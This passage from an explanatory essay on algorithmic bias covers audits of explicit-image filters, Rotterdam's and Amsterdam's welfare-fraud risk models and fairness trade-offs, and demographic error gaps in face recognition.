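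Matching the safe and explicit images on who appears in them does help. If dark-skinned people appear in 30% of both classes, or in 5% of both, then judging by skin tone alone, any image has a 50% chance of being explicit. A developer who can't get new images could use reweighting and count each safe photo of a dark-skinned person about eight times, but then 50 photos would have to represent every harmless picture of a dark-skinned person. The matching also has to cover combinations of features. If the dark-skinned people in the safe photos all wear office clothes, while some of the light-skinned people wear swimwear, the filter can still learn to associate the combination of dark skin and swimwear with pornography.

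An experiment on nude art shows that a filter may learn little that applies to images from outside its training sources. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) retrained three filters on nudes from the online collection WikiArt and pornography from Reddit. The retrained filters correctly classified more than 95% of new images from those two sources. But they accepted as safe only about 60% of 143 works by contemporary artists that online platforms had removed. The filter that had done best on these works before retraining fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. The works were hard cases because platforms had already censored them, but that does not explain why this filter did worse after retraining.

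Outsiders comparing commercial filters could easily have missed a racial gap. In *Nudity detection in AI*, Eden (2018) examined the 180 images used in a published comparison that included Clarifai's filter. All 90 nude images were of women, and he counted only 15 images with non-white women. A tester needs plenty of harmless photos of dark-skinned people to find the fault that Raji noticed.

### An audit of three other filters

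*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three filters that researchers use for tasks such as cleaning other models' training sets. NSFW-CNN learned from images on Reddit. CLIP-classifier learned from about 242,000 images in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures from the web. CLIP-distance was not trained specifically for this task. It uses CLIP, a general model that relates images to text, to measure how close a picture is to 17 undisclosed concepts. The image generator Stable Diffusion used CLIP-distance to black out unsuitable results.

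Leu and colleagues ran the filters on two sets of everyday photos, Google's Conceptual Captions (GCC) and Microsoft's COCO, using more than 11,000 images from each for the gender comparison. Annotators had already recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in the photos. The researchers counted every photo as safe, so a filter's false positive rate was the share of photos it flagged.

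| Filter and photos | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN, GCC | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| NSFW-CNN, COCO | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier, GCC | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| CLIP-classifier, COCO | 5.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| CLIP-distance, GCC | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| CLIP-distance, COCO | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The filters wrongly flagged women more often than men, by as much as 17.9 percentage points, though the difference was negligible for CLIP-distance on COCO. Most of the flagged women were doing something ordinary, such as playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. The filters flagged few men, and many of those looked feminine or did not conform to gender norms.

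As a control, the researchers used 11,685 pictures without any people. CLIP-classifier flagged only one of them, so its high error rate on the other photos had to do with the people in them. To find out what triggered it, the researchers hid random parts of a photo and watched how the score changed. The filter relied mainly on faces, especially women's. In one picture, its score depended most on a woman's face, although a man wearing far less stood beside her. CLIP-distance, by contrast, flagged 131 of the control pictures, and across the tests it also mistook sausages, bananas and doughnuts for explicit content.

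All three filters flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people in both sets of photos, the opposite of what Raji had seen. Leu and colleagues advise caution because they had about eight times as many photos of lighter-skinned people. Still, the largest gap is unlikely to be due to chance. CLIP-classifier flagged about 20 of the 1,048 GCC photos of darker-skinned people, but would have flagged about 88 at the rate for lighter-skinned people.

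Gender could explain part of the skin-tone gap, however. About 94% of the GCC photos that CLIP-classifier flagged in the gender comparison showed women, and the researchers report gender and skin tone separately. For gender alone to explain the gap, women would have to appear in about 43% of the lighter-skinned photos and only 7% of the darker-skinned ones. Such a large difference seems unlikely, but a smaller one would explain some of the gap.

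### Why the bias can point either way

The arithmetic behind the Clarifai case can also produce the opposite bias. If dark-skinned people appeared in 10% of the explicit images and 20% of the safe ones, a filter using skin tone alone would estimate a 33% chance that an image of a dark-skinned person was explicit, and a 53% chance for a light-skinned person. Raji's discovery is therefore no reason to expect every filter to be harsher on dark skin, since a developer who chooses different image sources may get a different bias.

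The same reasoning could explain the gap between women and men. Ordinary photo collections often show more men than women, and in the COCO photos the ratio is about 2.2 to 1. If a filter's safe examples have a similar mix while its pornographic examples show mostly women, a woman's face becomes evidence of pornography.

The audit can't confirm any of this, because the filters' training data are largely undocumented. Leu and colleagues could not find out how the 242,000 images for CLIP-classifier were chosen, and Schuhmann (2022) notes in *CLIP based NSFW Detector* that not all the labels had been checked by a person. CLIP-distance inherits whatever associations CLIP learned from its undisclosed data.

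More is known about NSFW-CNN. Its builder, the programmer Gant Laborde, trained it on about 300,000 images collected from hundreds of Reddit forums with ready-made scripts from *NSFW Data Scraper* (alex000kim, 2019). *NSFW Data Scraper* sorts images into five categories and describes one of them, "sexy", as "nude photos, playboy, bikini, etc." There is no count of who appears in any category. Laborde admits that looking through 1,000 images in detail would have covered only a tiny part of the set. He learned that the filter was too sensitive to women only when users of an online demonstration complained. He then retrained it with new images and found it far more accurate. Leu and colleagues probably tested a retrained version, which still flagged women several times as often as men.

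Clarifai's current filter is no easier to check. Clarifai's *nsfw-recognition* gives the dataset's size as about 8 million images, but includes no breakdown by skin tone or gender and no error rates for different groups. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has fixed the problem that Raji reported.

Biased labels are another possible cause. For The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photos through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and found that the tools rated women as more sexually suggestive than men in comparable pictures. When one of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, tested Microsoft's tool on himself bare-chested, he got a "raciness" score below 22%. The score was 97% when he wore a bra and 99% when the bra was merely next to him. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suspected that straight men had labelled the training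 photos and had judged women working out to be racy but men working out to be simply exercising. If she is right, including the same mix of people in both classes would not remove the bias.

Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer disputed the finding, saying that initial results did not suggest more false positives for women. The Guardian's individual examples cannot settle the dispute, because that would require error rates from a systematic sample.

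### Later tests

Before retraining their three filters, Riccio and colleagues also compared women and men in 3,173 nude artworks. Two filters wrongly flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men (8.3% against 5.5%, and 7.7% against 4.5%). The third, which Yahoo uses, flagged 35.0% of the women and 35.7% of the men, so its main problem was mistaking a great deal of art for pornography. The filter with the lowest error rate on art also missed more than a quarter of actual pornography. Leu and colleagues could not check for such leniency because they measured only false positives. They lacked reliable explicit test sets and had ethical objections to downloading such images.

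Researchers still use these filters, including in studies of gender bias. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) uses Laborde's filter to compare how often AI-generated pictures of different genders and races contain explicit content. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examines a sample of pictures from CivitAI, a site for sharing AI-generated images. In that sample, 85.4% of pictures showing women were rated above the mildest level, compared with 73.7% of those showing men. The site assigns its ratings partly with automatic filters, and the paper cites the audit by Leu and colleagues as a reason for caution. Some of the gap may come from the filters rather than the pictures, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell how much.

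## Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

A welfare office learns whether someone has broken the rules only by investigating them, so its case files depend on whom it chose to investigate, just as Clarifai's images depended on where the company looked for them. Rotterdam trained a fraud model on its past investigations with few safeguards against bias. Amsterdam took far more care, testing its model and largely removing a bias against migrants. But when the city tried the model on new applicants, the model was biased in the opposite direction.

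### Rotterdam's risk scores

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, and the city regularly checks whether they still qualify. From 2017 it chose many of the people to check with a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that spent nearly two years asking for the material. Rotterdam eventually handed over the model but refused to release the training data. It then accidentally released much of that data in the source code of a file of charts.

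The model used 315 inputs about each person, such as age, sex, neighbourhood and the length of their relationship. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of these were caseworkers' subjective assessments. One field recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

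The model used 500 decision trees to turn the facts into a risk score. Each tree applied up to nine tests, such as whether the person was a woman, and the result of each test determined which came next. The last result led to a number. During training, the program added the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrected some of the earlier trees' errors. The model combined the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by this score and typically investigated the top 1,000 to 1,500. Some only had to show documents, but investigators went into other people's homes and counted toothbrushes.

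The label recorded whether an earlier investigation had found a violation, deliberate or not. Recipients have to report small changes in their finances or living situation immediately, and many don't understand how. Someone who misread a form in Dutch therefore got the same label as someone who committed fraud deliberately. If people with poor Dutch had more violations in the files, some of the difference may have come from misunderstood forms.

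The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If that means it found 50% more violations, about 32 of every 100 people it selected had broken a rule, compared with 21 of every 100 chosen at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, called the model "essentially random guessing" after looking at another of the city's performance measures.

### How people got into the training data

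The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. The city had picked some at random, some because of anonymous tips, and some because they belonged to a group it had chosen to check, such as all the men in one postcode. Investigators had found violations in about half of all the cases, but in only about 21% of those picked at random.

The overall excess of violations would not by itself have changed the ranking much, because it raises everybody's score. The ranking becomes skewed when the city finds its cases in different ways for different groups. Suppose that 20% of women and 20% of men on welfare have broken a rule. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It also checks 1,000 women after tips from neighbours, which are sometimes right, and finds 500. Every case is labelled correctly, but the files now show violations for 50% of the women and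 20% of the men, so the model learns that being a woman is a sign of fraud.

Rotterdam declined to explain in detail how it had selected the people in its data, so nobody outside the city knows which groups the selection affected. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the files reflect Dutch welfare offices' long history of treating single and migrant mothers with particular suspicion. That history makes a skew against these mothers plausible, but it is not enough to establish whether the data was skewed or by how much.

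Rotterdam built a new model every year and always included the latest investigations in its training data, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a government database. This may have created a feedback loop, in which each model sent investigators to certain people and what they found became training data for the next model.

The loop does not always make a bias worse. In the invented example, the city investigates another 1,000 women, this time flagged by the model only because they are women. About 200 of them have broken a rule. The files then show violations for 700 of 2,000 women, or 35%, which weakens the false pattern. Extra patrols, by contrast, push arrest figures up.

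A welfare model could still reinforce its own bias if investigators searched harder when it had flagged someone, since a home visit can turn up mistakes that a document check would miss. The city maintained that it conducted every investigation in the same way. A bias can also survive if the city stops checking people with low scores, because it then never discovers their violations. Random checks protect against this, and Rotterdam kept doing them. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an advisory report on the Rotterdam case, recommends combining random samples with selection by experts and by algorithm for this reason.

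About 7% of the city's welfare recipients were under 27, so a representative training set of 12,707 people would have included about 880 of them, but the actual one had 52. Age was nevertheless by far the most important of the 315 facts, and younger people got higher scores. The model learned from thousands of cases that a 50-year-old was less risky than a 30-year-old, but its scores for people in their early twenties were based on very few cases.

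### Tests by gender and language

To isolate the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the training data. They changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, left the rest of each person's record alone, and ran both copies through the model. They classed people as high-risk if their score would have been in the top 10% of the original data. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to be classed as high-risk.

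The reporters did the same with language, giving everyone poor Dutch in one copy of the data and good Dutch in the other. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk in the copy with poor Dutch. The model had no field for ethnicity, but it had about 20 for language, which together were the strongest proxy for ethnicity the reporters could find. Most of these fields had little influence individually. On a scale where age scores 100, van Schie and colleagues report an importance of only 3.84 for spoken Dutch and 4.18 for having met the language requirement. Checking one field at a time could easily have missed their combined influence.

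These tests show that the model rated women and people with poor Dutch as riskier, but not whether the higher ratings were justified. Rotterdam withheld the labels, so the reporters could not calculate how often the model flagged innocent women compared with innocent men, or whether investigators had found more violations among women. The method also creates some profiles that would be rare in practice, such as a man over 60 with a small child. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones and got mostly similar results.

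Rotterdam's own court of audit had already warned the city in a 2021 investigation, summarised on the page Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*. The auditors said that low literacy was a proxy that could bias the results, and found that the city had not done enough to prevent this. That year the city removed the fields for sex and spoken Dutch, among others. But it kept a field for a mother's age when she had her first child, which made the sex of many of the people concerned nearly certain.

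The city suspended the model in late 2021, more than a year before the reporters published their tests. It tried to develop a better one, found that it could not rule out discrimination by origin, and gave up. In its register, the city states that the algorithm did not process age or health status, but the city's own list of variables has age at the top and includes psychological problems. Van Schie and colleagues took the list from a letter by the responsible alderman.

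### Amsterdam's more careful model

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 to screen people when they applied for welfare rather than afterwards. Caseworkers already read every application and sent the doubtful ones to investigators, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them.

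Smart Check used 15 facts instead of 315, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model that let staff see how each fact affected the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department, where an employee first checked whether they needed investigating.

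The curators took their labels from about 3,400 past investigations. The label was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted its staff could interpret subjectively. If staff had been quicker to see a problem in a foreigner's file, the model would learn the same bias, as Franglen's program did at St George's.

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, which also investigated Smart Check, confirmed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that it also wrongly flagged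 men 14% more often than women.

### Four measures of one result

The figure of 30% depends on a choice of measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four from the original model's results.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
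| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (the false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model flagged 44% of those who were non-Dutch and 26% of those who were Dutch. By that measure the gap was about 70% rather than 30%. A defender of the model could cite the fact that its flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, since only a third of those flags were wrong.

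The measures disagree because the two groups had different base rates, meaning different shares of applicants labeled worth investigating. These shares can be calculated from the table. The model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants, or 25.86% of those labeled not worth investigating. That group therefore made up 13.70 ÷ 0.2586, or about 53%, of Dutch applicants, and the other 47% were labeled worth investigating. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 ÷ 0.4388) gives about 40% labeled not worth investigating and 60% labeled worth investigating.

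Both base rates are very high. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the sample behind these figures probably contained far more doubtful cases than an ordinary month's applications. The gap between 47% and 60% does not prove that non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes, because subjective labels and the way the city chose its cases could each have produced some of it. The table's measures of wrong flags are all calculated as if the labels were correct.

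The city decided to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants. It reasoned that an unjustified investigation is a burden, and that each group should bear the same amount of it. The choice is defensible, but innocent people in different groups can still have different chances of being flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rate would be about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate.

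### Reweighting the past cases

To remove the bias, the city reweighted the training data, concentrating on Western and non-Western nationality. The standard method, from the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, calculates a weight for each combination of nationality and label. The weight is the number of cases there would be with that combination if nationality and label were unrelated, divided by the number actually in the data.

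Suppose, with invented numbers, that the files contain 600 people with a Western nationality, 45% of whom have the label "investigation-worthy", and 400 with a non-Western one, 60% of whom have it. Altogether 510 of the 1,000 people, or 51%, have the label. If nationality made no difference, 51% of each group would have it.

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if nationality made no difference | Weight |
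|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

During training, the program multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the weight of the case. For non-Western applicants, the penalty is now larger than before if there was nothing to investigate and smaller if the applicant was worth investigating. In the weighted data, 51% of each group is worth investigating, so a fact that only hints at someone's nationality no longer helps the model predict the label. This is the same idea as matching the explicit and safe images on skin tone.

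Amsterdam raised and lowered its weights in this pattern. This gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, at least on the old applications. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

The city did not try to correct any other bias, however, and reweighting by nationality can make other biases worse. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the gap grew after the reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that even if the model treated migrants fairly on average, it might still discriminate against a combination of groups, such as women with a migration background.

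Reweighting also moves mistakes from one group to another. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured this in 3,000 rounds of simulated data about a medical condition. In one set-up, 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority had the condition. The model missed 30.7% of the minority's cases before reweighting and 36.8% afterwards. The gap between the two groups' shares of missed cases shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift.

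A welfare applicant usually benefits when the model misses them, unlike a patient whose diagnosis is missed. In Amsterdam, reweighting therefore stood to harm the group with the lower base rate, because it raises their scores. Whether that is unfair depends on the labels. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled too many migrants as worth investigating, reweighting would make the model more accurate. Ionescu and colleagues assumed accurate labels, and they note that biased labels can reverse their conclusion.

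### What the impossibility result rules out

After the reweighting, the false positive rates moved closer together, but the gap in how often the flags were wrong became much wider. There is a mathematical reason why these measures can conflict. Let b be a group's base rate, w the share of its flags that are wrong, and c the share of its worthy cases that the model catches. Then:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w) × c

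For every correct flag there are w/(1 − w) wrong ones. Correct flags make up b × c of the group, so wrong ones make up b × c × w/(1 − w). Dividing that by 1 − b, the share with nothing to investigate, gives the false positive rate. In Amsterdam's first results, c was about 44% for Dutch applicants and 59% for non-Dutch ones, and the formula reproduces the false positive rates in the table, 26% and 44%.

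If the city had made w and c the same for both groups, base rates of 47% and 60% would still have made the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants about 1.7 times the rate for Dutch applicants. The two rates would be equal only if the model's flags were never wrong, because w and both false positive rates would then be zero.

This is the impossibility result, which Kleinberg and colleagues and Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2016. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) states that a model can have equally reliable predictions and equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports that if base rates differ, a model can flag both groups equally often and have equal error rates only if it is useless as a predictor.

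The debate had started over COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) summarises the result for such systems as "you can't have it all".

The theorem implies that some gap must remain, but not that every improvement must widen another gap. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstated Amsterdam's problem when it compared it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Suppose that, in each group, a better model flagged 80% of the cases worth investigating and 10% of the rest. At Amsterdam's base rates, the gap in flagging would fall from 18.5 to 8.9 points, the gap in wrong flags as a share of all flags from 6.3 to 4.6, and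 the gap in wrong flags as a share of all applicants from 4.0 to 1.3. The gap in false positive rates would disappear.

A developer can also equalise some of the measures and leave the rest. According to *Fairness Metrics* (2020), a model can catch the same share of worthy cases in each group and have equally reliable flags if the developer accepts different false positive rates. Bell and Bynum (2023) prove in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models can have only small differences between groups on all of the main measures, even when the base rates differ moderately.

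Amsterdam's model did not catch 80% of the cases, so the city did face this conflict. The simplest way to protect non-Dutch applicants was to flag only those with stronger evidence against them. Flags for non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags for Dutch applicants, and this change would normally make them even more reliable.

### The 2023 pilot

In mid-2023 the city tried the reweighted model on almost 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. Its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to uncover a problem. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

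The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model, but the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, still states the finding from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

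### Why the bias may have reversed

The training data can explain the excess investigations. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, so the model started from roughly even odds. Caseworkers flagged only 7% of ordinary applicants. If that is the share worth investigating, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a chance of only about 9% in practice. Rotterdam avoided this problem by ranking people and selecting those at the top, but Amsterdam used a fixed cutoff. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cutoff was too low and would have been easy to raise. The low cutoff does not explain why the wrongful flags shifted towards Dutch people and women.

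One possible explanation is that the reweighting overcorrected. The city had chosen weights to cancel the link between nationality and the label in its old files. If that link was weaker among the 2023 applicants, the same weights would have biased the model against Dutch people. Ionescu and colleagues saw something similar with one type of model, a single decision tree. Before reweighting, it missed cases in the two groups about equally often. Afterwards, the gap was 4.3 points in the opposite direction. The comparison is loose, because their models used group membership as an input and Smart Check did not.

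Overcorrection for nationality also doesn't explain the reversal for gender well. The city had not reweighted by gender, yet a model that had wrongly flagged more men now wrongly flagged more women. Something else must have changed, unless gender and nationality were closely linked among the applicants. Different people may have been applying, or investigators may have changed their idea of what was worth investigating now that their decisions had consequences. A flag counts as wrongful only if an investigator finds nothing, so if investigators had become stricter with foreigners' files, fewer of the flags on foreigners would have counted as mistakes.

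Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% gap would mean that it had wrongly flagged about 98 of the women. A difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time with a model that treated men and women the same.

None of these explanations is proven. To tell them apart, the city could have also run the original model on the pilot's applications and had the same investigators judge a random sample of old and new files without knowing which model had flagged them.

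### The caseworkers' own bias

Before the pilot, the city had tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way as the model, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were biased too. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The original model had shown the opposite biases, even though the city had trained it on its own staff's investigations.

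This makes Smart Check a less simple example of a model copying human bias than St George's. The model learned from the outcomes of investigations, not from caseworkers' first decisions about whom to investigate, and the two can have different biases. Even so, the pilot wrongly flagged people from the same groups as the caseworkers had. That might be a coincidence, or both results might reflect how investigators judged the files they received.

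Amsterdam's comparison between the model and the caseworkers is weaker for the pilot than for the first test. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could only compare it with the caseworkers' earlier results. Rotterdam's auditors found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than the older methods.

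When Amsterdam stopped the Smart Check pilot, it went back to relying on its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the city returning to a process it knew was biased. The Participation Council, a committee that included welfare recipients, had persuaded the city to use fewer facts and leave out age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too.

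The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases. By June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

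## Datasets of faces

For years, the standard tests of face analysis software contained mostly light-skinned people. Developers often reported one average score, whereas Amsterdam tested its welfare model on each group of applicants separately to see whom it was flagging by mistake. When two researchers built a more balanced test in 2017, they found that three commercial products gave the wrong gender for between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

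### Whose photos were easy to collect

To learn to recognise people, a system needs several photos of each person, in different light and from different angles, with a name attached. In the 2000s, the news was an easy place to find such photos. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild, an early and very influential dataset, took faces from Yahoo News photos whose captions named the people in them. Later collectors turned to celebrities. MS-Celeb-1M contains ten million images of about 100,000 public figures. Google and Meta could also use photos that their own users had uploaded and labelled.

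The curators looked for people with many named photos, which left out nearly everyone who wasn't famous. This also left out many women and people of colour, because the people in the news were mostly white men. Labeled Faces in the Wild was about 77.5% male and 83.5% white.

Software also affected which faces were included, because collectors usually ran a face detector over a huge number of photos and kept the faces it found. If the detector tended to miss dark-skinned faces in poor light, fewer of those faces reached the dataset, and the next system had fewer of them to learn from.

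### Guessing gender, matching and searching

People often use "facial recognition" for three different tasks. Gender classification predicts whether the person in a photo is male or female. Verification checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. Identification searches a database for the person in a photo, as police do with a picture of an unknown suspect. A product can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

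Verification and identification work similarly. The model turns each face into a list of numbers, and a program compares two lists to get a similarity score. Training adjusts the model so that two photos of the same person score higher and photos of two different people score lower. Whoever runs the system picks a cutoff, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Raising the cutoff reduces false positives but causes more false negatives.

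A shortage of training examples can directly cause false positives. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme case of a model whose training photos include only one Black person. Dark skin would be enough to identify that person, so the model would never have to learn what distinguishes one Black face from another. It could then give photos of two different Black people a high similarity score.

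Searching a large database makes a small error rate much more serious. If f is the chance that two strangers match, and the program compares a photo with N strangers one at a time, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Suppose f is one in 100 million and N is one million. The chance of a false match is then about 1%. For a group whose f is 20 times as high, it is about 18%. (Some search programs don't work by comparing photos one at a time, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points out, so they need separate tests.)

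### Gender Shades

The best-known audit in this field, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested only gender classification. Buolamwini and Gebru began by checking who was in two existing test sets. The US government had released the first, IJB-A, in 2015 as a geographically diverse collection. Of its 500 people, 79.6% had lighter skin, and only 22 were darker-skinned women. In the second, Adience, 86.2% had lighter skin.

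The researchers therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because their parliaments had many women and most people there have either fairly dark or fairly light skin. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this test set, compared with 4.4% of IJB-A.

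In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of people whose gender each product got wrong.

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

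The last column depends heavily on who is in the test. With IJB-A's mix of people and the same error rates for each group, IBM's overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%, even though the product would still have misclassified a third of darker-skinned women.

Poor photos clearly can't explain the whole gap in error rates. Many of the photos from Africa had lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the results for the South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality and included people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the zero error rate for them is not very precise.

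### What the companies changed

Deborah Raji, who had come to the subject through Clarifai's filter for explicit images, joined Buolamwini for a second audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group. Only Face++ and IBM had started with error rates high enough to fall by 30.4 points, which would have left either company at about 4%.

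The second audit also covered two companies that the first had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, although their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%. Raji and Buolamwini were studying whether public criticism makes companies act, and the contrast with the companies named in the first audit suggests that it does. The evidence would be stronger with earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, which might also have been improving.

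These audits show that the products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than anyone else. They are weaker evidence about the training data, because none of the three original companies had disclosed what it trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the data included too few people with certain face shapes or ways of presenting their gender, and that these traits often went together with darker skin. That is plausible, but the choice of cutoff between "male" and "female" could also have contributed. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, as one would expect if it labeled ambiguous dark faces "male". Moving the cutoff would have shifted some of the errors from women to men without any new data.

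The quick improvement shows that the errors were avoidable. However, a new version can differ in training data, model and cutoff at once, so the improvement does not show which change mattered most.

### False matches in the American government's tests

NIST runs the largest regular tests of matching and searching. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on large collections of photos that the companies can't see. To compare groups, it uses good-quality portraits and sets one cutoff for everybody, so that about one in 33,000 pairs of strangers matches overall.

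Using NIST's results from March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists reports that the ten best face recognition systems produced, on average, about 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The false positive rate was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. These differences can compound. The best system falsely matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

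The most extreme ratios are also the least certain, because NIST has fewer photos of such narrow groups. Wrong names in the records add to the uncertainty. If the same woman appears under two names, a correct match between her photos is counted as a false positive, and such naming errors may be more common in some countries' records. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the report's authors that in practice the gap between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5. He has an obvious interest in a low figure, but he may also have seen more real-world use than NIST's test covers.

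False match rates in searches also differ widely between demographic groups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by the scientist who presents NIST's results, describes a system whose cutoff was set to produce a false match in one search out of 500 overall. The rate was one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

False negatives vary much less between groups than false positives do, and they often come from bad photographs. A camera will cause them if it underexposes dark skin or if nobody adjusts it for very tall or very short people. False positives occur even with excellent photos, which is one reason NIST names under-representation in the training data as a possible cause.

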